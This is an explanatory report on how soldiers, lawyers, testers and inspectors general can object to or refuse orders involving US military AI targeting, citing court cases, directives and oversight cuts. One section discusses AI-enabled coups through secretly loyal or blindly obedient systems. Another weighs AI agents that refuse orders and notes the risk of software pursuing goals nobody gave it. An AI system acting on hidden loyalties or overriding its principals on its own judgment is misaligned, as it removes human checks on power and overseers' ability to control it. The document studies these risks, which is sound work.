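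Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that commanders may not lawfully use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they use it, so the order to rely on opaque software in a town could be wrong from the start. Filler faults the commander who authorized it, and compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering fire on an unverified report. This is a good reason to hold the colonel responsible afterwards, but it is less useful to the lieutenant, because she doesn't know what testing he has seen. Filler also warns that refusing to use AI can cause harm. If analysts without the software would misidentify half of the trucks in that town, rejecting it would put more civilians at risk.

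Army doctrine, which Maurer quotes, tells soldiers who perceive an order as unlawful to try to understand it, which may include asking the person who issued it to clarify, and to get legal advice if the issue is complex. So she can ask when the image was taken, whether anyone has seen the truck fire and whether a drone can look again. A military lawyer on duty can help if there is time. Maurer notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top Army and Air Force lawyers in February 2025, saying they would be "roadblocks." A lawyer who remembers the dismissals may hesitate to tell a colonel to stop.

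Delay is riskier than asking. She must obey an order immediately unless it states or implies that she may wait, and she commits the offense if she declares that she won't obey and makes no move to comply. Her best argument for more time is the duty to verify the target, and its strength depends on the reason for the deadline. If the truck is raising its launch tubes toward American troops, a second look may not be feasible. If it has been parked for an hour and the 20-second deadline is only a software setting, another drone pass is feasible and she has a strong argument for one.

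Now suppose she enlarges the image and sees children climbing out of the back, and no launcher. She tells the colonel, who sees the same picture and orders her to approve the strike anyway. Both now know they would be attacking civilians. She must refuse, and if she approves the strike, she cannot use the order as a defense. The case is harder if the colonel replies that a reliable source saw fighters load rockets into the truck that morning. She would then have to judge whether the expected deaths of the children would be excessive, possibly without seeing his source.

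If she refuses on the error rate alone, the colonel will probably replace her. She could be court-martialed, and the judge would start by inferring that the order was lawful.

### Orders to build, test or switch on

Most people who work on military AI never approve a strike. A captain ordered to improve truck-recognition software, or to test it on a range, is being told to do ordinary military work that involves no attack. The inference that an order is lawful is strongest in such cases. She would have better grounds for refusing if the project itself were illegal, as work on a biological weapon would be. A target-recognition model has many lawful uses, and her fear that someone will misuse it does not make the order to write it unlawful. A weapons review determines whether the finished weapon can be used lawfully.

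A service member can refuse more safely when the order concerns paperwork. Suppose the software fails in towns and her superior tells her to sign a report saying it passed. A false official statement is a crime under Article 107 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and a person of ordinary sense knows that signing a false report is wrong, so she doesn't need a theory of autonomous warfare to refuse. An order to leave tests in towns out of the program is less clearly unlawful, since it may only reflect a tight budget.

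Switching on an autonomous weapon can be much closer to ordering a strike. A crew that launches a loitering munition to search a valley for radars may have no further chance to intervene. Filler describes a view that the United States and several allied militaries increasingly hold, in which people exercise judgment when they authorize a system and set its limits, so responsibility moves to an earlier stage. The chance to refuse also comes earlier, when the officer who starts the search has to judge what the weapon will find over the next hour and whether its limits will keep it away from civilians.

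That officer may have days to object, while the lieutenant had 20 seconds, but her evidence is weaker. The lieutenant could see children, whereas the officer can only say that some radar in the valley might turn out to be next to a school. Unless the area is full of civilians or the weapon is known to exceed its boundaries, her objection is a prediction, and courts are unlikely to find an order obviously illegal because of something that might happen later. A civilian engineer who declines the same assignment risks dismissal rather than a court-martial, but the argument over the facts would be much the same.

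### Major Hering's question

Asking questions about an order can also be risky. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch nuclear missiles. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order was valid, and in particular that it came from a sane president.

Launch crews use codes to check that an order came through the authorized system, but the codes cannot show whether the president had good reasons for giving it. Hering, who had not said that he would refuse to launch, wanted to know what safeguards existed higher up. The Air Force answered that a missile officer had no need to know.

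The Air Force removed Hering from the course, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed without success and left the service in 1975, according to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum's *How the End Begins* (2011). Nobody charged him under Article 90 or 92, since he had disobeyed no order, but an administrative board could end his career without finding that he had broken the law.

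The Air Force had a serious argument, because nuclear deterrence depends on adversaries believing that crews will launch when told to, and a crew that reviewed the president's reasons would weaken that belief. Targeting a truck doesn't require nearly as much certainty that orders will be followed. But like Hering, the lieutenant can't see whether the reasons behind what she is given are good. She can only confirm that the recommendation came from approved software. If officers lose their posts for asking about those reasons, only officers who haven't asked will remain to act on the recommendations.

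### The illegal-orders video

Political conflict over this body of law began on November 18, 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services, released a video addressed to people now serving. They said that troops can and must refuse illegal orders. By then the administration had sent National Guard troops into American cities and begun the boat strikes. Critics complained that the video didn't identify any illegal order. President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death."

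One of the six was Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a retired Navy captain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* explains that he was the only one the Pentagon could recall to active duty and discipline, because military retirees remain under the Uniform Code. On January 5, 2026, Hegseth formally censured him and started proceedings that could lower his retired rank and pension. In his letter, Hegseth accused Kelly of a pattern of statements that "characterized lawful military operations as illegal" and of counseling troops to refuse related orders, and warned of criminal prosecution if Kelly continued.

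Kelly sued a week later. On February 12, in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the punishment while the case continued. He found that Kelly was likely to win his claim that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment. That same month, a grand jury refused to indict the lawmakers, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026).

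The government relied mainly on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision. According to Reason (2026), the justices upheld a prison sentence for a serving officer who had publicly urged soldiers to refuse to deploy during the Vietnam War. They held that the military's need for obedience justified limits on speech that would be unconstitutional for civilians. Leon replied that no court had ever applied that reasoning to retired service members, and he declined to do so.

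The government appealed, and a three-judge panel heard the case on May 7, 2026. Justice Department lawyer John Bailey told the judges that retired officers who want none of the military's obligations "must give up the benefits." Two of the judges appeared to lean toward Kelly and one toward the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. Cole (2026) reports in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* that Judge Nina Pillard said the Naval Academy teaches its students the same rule.

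The rule Kelly stated was hardly in dispute. FIRE, a free-speech organization, noted that it matches the Manual for Courts-Martial. Hegseth complained that Kelly had applied it to operations the government considered lawful. The lieutenant at the targeting desk would have the same difficulty. She can say that troops must refuse illegal orders, but once she says her unit's strikes are illegal, her superiors can accuse her of undermining discipline.

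She has less protection than Kelly because Leon's reasoning depended on Kelly's retirement. *Parker v. Levy* still governs people on active duty, and the injunction would not protect an officer who publicly urged others to stop approving AI recommendations. Even retirees have become careful. States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* describes a brief in which 41 former military leaders said that veterans were staying out of public debate for fear of official reprisal. Leon quoted that passage of the brief in his ruling.

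### If there is nobody left to refuse

Refusal can also stop people from seizing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, including soldiers willing to use force. If machines can do the soldiers' work, a small group that controls the machines no longer needs that cooperation. This could happen if leaders openly build military AI that is loyal to them, if someone builds a secret loyalty into a system during its development, or if a few people have sole access to capabilities that nobody else can match. The paper recommends legal limits on what government AI may do, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and controls that prevent one person from commanding the systems alone.

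Soldiers have sometimes stopped an attack by refusing to carry it out. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But one refusal is often not enough. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His troops went in under other officers, and a court sent him to prison. At My Lai, some soldiers refused to shoot, but others killed the villagers.

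Davidson and his co-authors are open to the objection that they rely on a check that seldom works, but they could answer that it does not have to work often. A leader who suspects that a tenth of his officers might refuse an order has to plan for it, and may never give the order. An army of machines known to be obedient would remove that worry. A machine-only coup is a distant prospect, since no country is close to replacing its whole army and the systems used against Iran still left approvals to people. But a staff of 20 that approves the targets once handled by 2,000 has far fewer people who might refuse, and each has less time to think.

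### Machines that refuse

As a possible remedy, *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to comply with important laws even when their users tell them not to. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about what they call AI henchmen, agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and willing to break the law. Fear of prison or second thoughts may stop a human henchman, but an AI agent might have neither. The paper also argues that the law can place duties on AI agents without granting them rights, and that the case for law-following design is especially strong for agents that exercise government power.

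In a targeting system, the proposal could work well for clear cases. The software could refuse to send a strike order against a building on the no-strike list, or against people it has identified as surrendering. Unlike a soldier, it would not risk a court-martial or a pension by refusing. Filler rejects the related argument that machines, which lack fear, fatigue and a desire for revenge, could follow the rules more consistently than soldiers under stress. He argues that this confuses consistency with morality, and that small differences between training and combat could lead to results that comply with the rules but are still indefensible.

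It is hardest to decide whether software should refuse an order when human lawyers cannot settle whether the order is legal. Software used to help with a boat strike would have to be designed to treat the strikes as either legal or illegal, and the administration and most outside experts disagree about which they are. If its designers trained it to accept the government's view, it would never refuse an order that the government had approved, even though refusing such orders matters most for preventing the danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe. If they trained it to accept the outside experts' view, a company's engineers would in effect have overruled the president on a question of law, without any voter or court having chosen them to do so.

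Mistaken refusals would also get people killed. An enemy who learned that a system stops when it detects a medical symbol could paint one on every rocket launcher. A unit under fire could lose its support because the system misidentified a flag. Soldiers can also be deceived or make mistakes, but a colonel can argue with a lieutenant or replace her, whereas one flaw in a widely used model would produce the same refusal in every unit at once. If the military can retrain the model overnight or switch suppliers, the model's refusal may last no longer than the lieutenant's.

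A commander who sees software ignore an order also cannot easily tell whether it has found a legal problem or is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, which would be an alignment failure. Designers could reduce the confusion by limiting what a refusal can do. The software might decline to proceed, give its legal reason and send the question to a human lawyer, with no other power to act against the order. The Army gives its own soldiers similar advice about doubtful orders. For the truck in the town, the software could pause and request a second drone pass, provided its designers had trained it to account for making most of its mistakes in towns.

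## Lawyers, testers and responsible-AI staff whose job includes objecting

The officials who approved the lieutenant's software for use in towns had months to decide, while she had 20 seconds to decide about the truck. They also had lawyers and testers whose job was to point out problems, and they could consult the staff of Responsible AI, the Defense Department's program to make AI systems lawful, safe and trustworthy. The lawyers, testers and Responsible AI staff can object without refusing an order or proving anything about their consciences, but most of them can only advise.

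Consider the loitering munition that searches for enemy radars. Between proposal and fielding, several people can formally object to it.

| Who objects | When | What the objection does |
|---|---|---|
| Service lawyer reviewing the weapon | Before development and before fielding | Normally stops the weapon, unless a more senior lawyer disagrees |
| Any of the three officials in the senior review | Before development and before fielding | Stops the weapon, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
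| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | During testing | Can hold up tests of a major program, but a bad report does not stop production |
| Responsible AI staff | At any stage | Advises |
| An office that refuses to endorse a document | Whenever the document circulates | Sends the dispute to a more senior official |

### Legal reviews and the dismissed lawyers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not bind the United States, but the Pentagon has required its own weapons reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted. A lawyer in the service that wants the weapon asks whether any rule bans that type of weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning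 that forces could not direct it at a particular military target.

Few AI weapons will fail that last test. Suppose the munition, like the lieutenant's software, is wrong 2 percent of the time in open desert and 42 percent of the time in towns. Forces could still use it lawfully in the desert, so it is not inherently indiscriminate. A careful lawyer might approve it on condition that nobody launches it over a town. The military then has to include that condition in manuals and training, because the crew may never see the legal opinion.

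The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Before fielding, senior officials must verify that lawyers have completed a legal review. The directive does not explicitly require a favorable review, but it separately requires the services to support only weapons that are consistent with the law. A service that went ahead after an adverse opinion would be breaking department policy. It could instead seek a different answer from the department's General Counsel, a political appointee who coordinates on the legality of weapons that go to senior review.

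Software that only recommends targets may escape both reviews. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and a program that ranks buildings for an analyst is not obviously a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system would require a new definition. If the department adopted one, lawyers would have a clearer duty to examine the ranking that the analyst using Maven distrusts.

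Each service's judge advocate general, its most senior uniformed lawyer, heads the corps that supplies many of these reviewers. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed two of them, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger of the Army and Charles Plummer of the Air Force. He also announced he would fill the Navy post, which had only an acting head. He said he wanted sound constitutional advice and complained that a small, insulated group of officers had been choosing one another for the jobs.

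Federal law forbids anyone in the department to interfere with a judge advocate general's independent legal advice, but it did not stop Hegseth from replacing the officers who give it. A secretary is entitled to want lawyers he trusts. The services rarely publish their weapons reviews, so it is hard to know whether the dismissals have made any of them more lenient. But a lieutenant colonel drafting an adverse opinion on a weapon the secretary favors now has a reason to worry about her career that she did not have in 2024.

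### Three officials who must agree

Under Directive 3000.09, the munition needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Any of these officials can stop the munition by withholding approval.

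Before development they must verify that the munition's design will keep its attacks within the area and time its commanders intend, and that it will break off or ask an operator if it cannot. An engineer who has watched the munition leave that area in a simulation can point to a specific requirement that it fails, which would carry more weight than a general worry about risk. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

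Many weapons never go to these officials for review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the review "incredibly rigorous" but notes that a weapon can avoid it by meeting an exemption. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons and other equipment. It does not cover cyber weapons. Program staff should document any exemption before development and again before fielding, which gives a colleague who thinks they have misclassified the weapon two good opportunities to object.

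An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the approval no longer covers them. Someone has to decide this for each software update, and the people who know the update best usually work for the program. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision had clarified the process without adding major limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association said it was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

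A working group of representatives from the legal, testing, AI and other offices supports the three officials but has no vote. Its members and other staff can make a disagreement hard to ignore through formal non-concurrence. A Pentagon office that drafts a policy or an approval memo circulates it to other offices, which reply that they concur or do not concur. An office that does not concur explains why, and the drafters try to settle the dispute before sending the document to the decision-maker. The decision-maker can still sign it, but the objection stays in the file, where an inspector general or a congressional committee may later find it. An engineer cannot formally non-concur alone, because the head of her office must adopt her objection as the office's position.

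Even a refusal by one of the three officials may not be final. In cases of urgent military need, any official involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. If the under secretary for policy refused to approve the munition, a colleague who wanted it could request a waiver, and the deputy secretary would have to decide whether the need was urgent enough.

### The January 2026 strategy

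Hegseth made speed the department's priority in three memoranda on AI, data and innovation issued on January 9, 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). The department's AI strategy cites President Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI (Department of War, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media & Research, *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

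The strategy also redefined Responsible AI. In 2022 the department had presented it as a way to speed adoption by giving people reasons to trust AI. GAO reports that under the new strategy, Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a vendor's list of deadlines, lists 180 days for officials to make sure that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

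The department reasonably argues that elected officials and the law, not a software company, should decide what the armed forces may do. But using a target recognizer can be lawful even if it is mediocre. A tester who thinks it isn't ready could once have cited both the department's own safety rules and the vendor's stricter terms. Under the new contracts, she has to rely on the department's rules.

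Those rules may also be waived. GovCIO Media & Research describes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so on that description the board could waive much of it, including the senior review, but it could not waive the law of armed conflict or the test reports that Congress requires by statute. An objector who can cite a statute is therefore in a stronger position than one who can cite only the directive.

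### Whether the human-judgment rule survives

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further, saying that the January strategy had "apparently removed" a requirement about human judgment. That requirement, in paragraph 1.2.a of Directive 3000.09, is that designers leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

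Human Rights Watch seems to have mistaken a change in priorities for a change in the rule. The paragraph is in the January 2023 text, which Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described as the latest version when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it on June 5, five months after the strategy.

The rule has always been weaker than it sounds, however. As Human Rights Watch (2023) complained, neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what "appropriate" means. CSIS points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in department policy. The rule also concerns how engineers design a weapon. A munition designed to let its crew think before launching could still comply if a tired crew launched it without thinking, although separate provisions require users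 to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February, its spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department did not want AI weapons to operate without human involvement and was asking to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. His statement fits the directive, but it leaves the department to decide how much involvement is enough.

Trump's June order, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new version is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That aim does not require the drafters to keep or remove the sentence on human judgment. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the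 definitions without replacing them.

Members of Congress have pressed for safeguards in the meantime. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a senator asked how the new version would protect against the risks of autonomous weapons and of targets recommended by AI. In the letter, Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such weapons, has staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defense bill would make human judgment a legal requirement, turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, and require incidents to be reported to Congress. The bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, so lawyers could keep arguing about its meaning. But once the requirement was law, a board that can waive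 only non-statutory rules could no longer set it aside.

### The test office

Operational testers test a weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent trying to defeat it. Directive 3000.09 requires such testing for autonomous weapons, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and more testing after software changes. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work across the department, along with live-fire testing, which grew out of a 1980s dispute over an armored vehicle.

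The director approves the test plans of major programs. By law, such a program cannot move beyond low-rate production until Congress has received the director's report on whether it works. The secretary can buy the weapon even if the report is unfavorable, but committee members can ask him why. Smaller and faster programs get less attention. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" route, which speeds up fielding by skipping some of the usual steps. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests the law requires.

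On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, end contractor support within seven days, and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and wrote that the changes would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces. The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

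Its list of programs also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. At the recovered figure of 45 civilian positions, that is nearly four programs per position, compared with about two before the cuts, although not every position belongs to a reviewer. Some programs left the list for harmless reasons, such as finished testing, cancellation or merger. In other cases the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary.

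GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the programs that remained. Reviewers said they had more programs than before, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They have an interest in saying that the office needs more people, but other evidence supports them. Stopping work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and a loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs. The reorganization also closed the emerging technologies directorate, though it created units for cyber and space. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

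The Pentagon's replies have been limited. The director told GAO that he was trying to turn the temporary deputy roles, which his reviewers now fill alongside their own work, into senior supervisory posts. Under pressure from Congress, the office began analyzing its staff and workload, and that analysis was still under way in June 2026. The office had missed a separate deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected testing. Hegseth defended the larger trade-off in a November 2025 speech announcing an overhaul of how the department buys weapons, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

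He meant that troops may be in more danger waiting for a perfect weapon than receiving an imperfect one. This can be true of a drone that breaks down, because its crew will notice and can report the problem. The argument is less convincing for the munition that crosses its boundary, because its crew may not learn of the fault until the munition has hit the wrong place. Testers are responsible for finding such faults before fielding, and a reviewer with four programs has less time to look for them in each.

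### Responsible AI staff

Responsible AI staff can warn people about a system but have no power to stop it. According to GAO, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. The guidance is based on five principles adopted in 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In a senior review, the three officials must verify that the weapon's AI will be consistent with these principles, so Responsible AI staff could use evidence to persuade one of them to withhold approval.

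That AI office used to report directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) calls the change "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran an earlier AI office, said it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters thought it would get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. For someone with a safety objection, the main consequence is that the office now reports to an official whose task is to deliver AI quickly, and who is also one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development.

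The division that runs the program has also been short of staff. A 2023 memo gave it ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but it had filled only three as of February 2026, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's October report, adds that the AI office thought it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while restructuring. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

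The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. AI office officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they could have used help with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, struggled to find out what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council is meeting again, but GAO warned that it could stop again because no charter specifies how often it must meet or what its members must do.

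GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each, a sample too small to describe the whole department. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases respondents said no requirement for the system matched the Responsible AI tenets, the priorities the department set in 2021. In three cases they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said vendors disclosed too little about their models. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials said AI projects did not always follow the guidelines closely.

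These gaps can leave an objector without evidence. If nobody monitors a system's output, an ethics specialist who suspects that its errors have risen since the tests cannot show it. However, nine of the ten organizations had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so.

The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. Agreeing to the second will change little if the AI office continues to leave the positions empty. The defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A lone reviewer could use that standard to assess a model, but would still need enough time to do it.

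### Britain's named officers

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so its weapons reviews are a treaty obligation. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence published additional internal rules on AI in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Like Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 is policy and not a statute, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament.

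Unlike Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons, JSP 936 covers military AI in general. It would apply to a British version of Maven even if no lawyer considered the software a weapon. Each of the main defence organizations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its AI follows the ministry's ethical principles. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and riskier projects need more senior approval. On autonomous weapons, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as vague as the American wording.

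A British analyst who distrusted the software's ranking of three buildings would at least know which officer was responsible for the software. But that officer works for the organization that wants to use it and, unlike the American test director, has no duty to report to the legislature.

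## Complaints to inspectors general and Congress, and protection from reprisal

The Pentagon's inspector general reports to the legislature, unlike Britain's Responsible AI officers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress has created 70 such offices across the federal government, and they send their findings and recommendations directly to Congress. Soldiers, civilian employees and contractors' staff can all complain to the Pentagon's office without disobeying orders or opposing war. But an inspector general can only investigate and recommend, so a commander who receives a critical report may keep using the software.

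### From the hotline to a recommendation

Suppose the analyst who uses Maven has compared 60 recommended buildings with newer imagery and found that nine look like homes or shops. Her unit's log records all 60 as verified, and her supervisor has told her to stop checking. She can complain to several inspectors general, who differ in independence. The one on her base usually works for the senior commander there. Each service's inspector general answers to that service's leaders, and Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) notes that these offices have limits that federal inspectors general do not. The Defense Department's inspector general, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, runs a hotline for the whole department.

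Hotline staff decide whether a service member's complaint contains enough detail to check and who should handle it. They send many complaints to the service or agency concerned, which may pass them further down. A complaint meant to bypass her commander could therefore reach an officer who works for that commander's boss. The investigator should be independent of the people accused, but may still need their help to understand the software they run.

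Before anyone opens an investigation, staff assess whether the allegation is credible and would amount to wrongdoing if true. An investigator then collects records, interviews witnesses and decides whether the allegation is more likely than not to be true. In this case the investigator could substantiate a charge that the supervisor falsified the log and still not learn why the software chose those nine buildings.

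An audit or evaluation would suit the software better than an investigation, because it examines a program instead of a person. The inspector general also completes far more of them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 93 reports and advisories on programs between April and September 2025, with 353 recommendations, against 16 completed investigations of senior-official misconduct, reprisal and related complaints. Managers can take years to act on a recommendation. In fiscal 2016 the office recommended that the department compile a complete list of its payments so that it could estimate how many were improper, and in 2025 the department still had no such list.

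By law, an inspector general may not reveal an employee's identity without her consent unless doing so is unavoidable. This does little to protect someone on a small team, because her supervisor will guess who complained if only six people can see the log and she has been arguing about imagery for a month.

### Whether "the model behaves strangely" is a complaint

An inspector general can investigate most of what the department does. The secretary can block an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he judges that national security requires it, but he must give Congress his reasons. A complaint about targeting software could easily involve both plans and intelligence.

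The more common difficulty is showing wrongdoing. Whistleblower laws cover reports of violations of law or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A person needs only a reasonable belief that the evidence shows one of these, even if that belief turns out to be mistaken. Reporting only that a model behaves strangely does not fit any of these categories.

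Courts read "gross mismanagement" narrowly. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), a federal appeals court held that criticism of a lawful policy qualifies only if the agency's error is so serious that reasonable people could not debate it. Reasonable people disagree about how many mistakes a targeting tool may make, so a complaint about its error rate may not qualify. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the same court assessed danger to the public by considering how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be. The analyst can address all three if nine of 60 buildings on a current strike list look civilian. It is less clear whether lawmakers meant "the public" to include foreign civilians in a war zone.

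Her complaint about the log is stronger, because a false official record is a violation of law and an investigator can compare the entries with the imagery without knowing anything about machine learning. She could attach the 60 results, give the dates she told her supervisor, and ask for both an evaluation of the tool and an investigation of the log. If a strike has already hit one of the buildings, the duty to report suspected violations of the law of war also applies.

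A complaint might instead concern software that ranked buildings in a way nobody could explain, even though everyone kept honest records and followed the rules. An inspector general could choose to evaluate the software, but the complaint would not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Staff sorting hundreds of allegations of fraud and harassment might reasonably send the complaint back to the program office as a technical question.

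### The strike at Baghuz

Dean Korsak had much better evidence than the analyst. On March 18, 2019, an American F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd near Baghuz, the last Syrian town the Islamic State held. A jet then dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on survivors. Staff at the US air operations center in Qatar were watching through a drone's high-definition camera and had seen women and children. A secret special operations unit had called in the strike as self-defense, which let it skip much of the usual vetting. Central Command later said the unit had been watching lower-quality video from another drone.

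Korsak, then a lieutenant colonel and Air Force lawyer at the center, thought he might have witnessed a war crime. He told the units involved to keep their video and reported the strike to his superiors and to the Air Force's criminal investigators. One of the investigators' officers replied that agents would probably not look into it, because they usually examined civilian deaths only when press attention or a local outcry seemed possible.

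He then went to the Defense Department's inspector general. The office began an inquiry, but according to the New York Times its report stalled and officials removed all mention of the strike. Gene Tate, an evaluator there who had worked on the case, told the newspaper that he lost his job after criticizing the lack of action.

Two years after the bombing, Korsak wrote to the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He accused senior officers of deliberately avoiding the normal process for approving strikes and said that a unit had made false entries in its strike logs. Much of his material was classified, so he asked to discuss it over secure channels. He added that writing to them put him at great risk of military retaliation.

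The Times published the story in November 2021, 32 months after the strike. Central Command then acknowledged 80 deaths, counting 16 of the dead as fighters and four as civilians, and said it could not classify the other 60. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett, who reported in May 2022 that the bombs had killed 52 fighters and four civilians. Garrett found no violation of the law of war. He found that several levels of command had broken the rules on reporting and investigating civilian casualties, and the department disciplined nobody.

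Garrett's review upheld Korsak's complaint that the military had mishandled its reports but rejected his most serious allegation. Readers may doubt a general's judgment of other officers, though Garrett had access to classified evidence that the newspaper lacked. The delay matters to a complainant regardless of who was right. Korsak was a military lawyer with video of a particular event, and he knew which offices to approach and tried nearly all of them, so an analyst with a spreadsheet of doubtful recommendations has little reason to expect a quicker answer.

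### Writing to Congress

A member of Congress who receives a complaint often forwards it to the service's liaison office, which asks the command for facts and drafts a reply. Committees have more influence, because they write the department's budget and laws, can summon witnesses, and employ staff with security clearances. Members can also ask the inspector general to act, as senators did on October 17, 2025. The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) announced the resulting evaluation almost seven months later.

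Federal law prohibits anyone from restricting a service member's lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general. Inspectors ask whether the accused officer's words or actions would have deterred someone in the service member's position. The DoD Office of Inspector General substantiated two such cases between April and September 2025. An Air Force colonel in Hawaii spoke to an Army major in a way that would have discouraged a reasonable officer from continuing to talk to Congress, partly because of the colonel's rank and dismissive manner. A Navy captain, also in Hawaii, instructed a lieutenant commander in writing to "not communicate" with "other entities" on certain matters, without exempting Congress and inspectors general.

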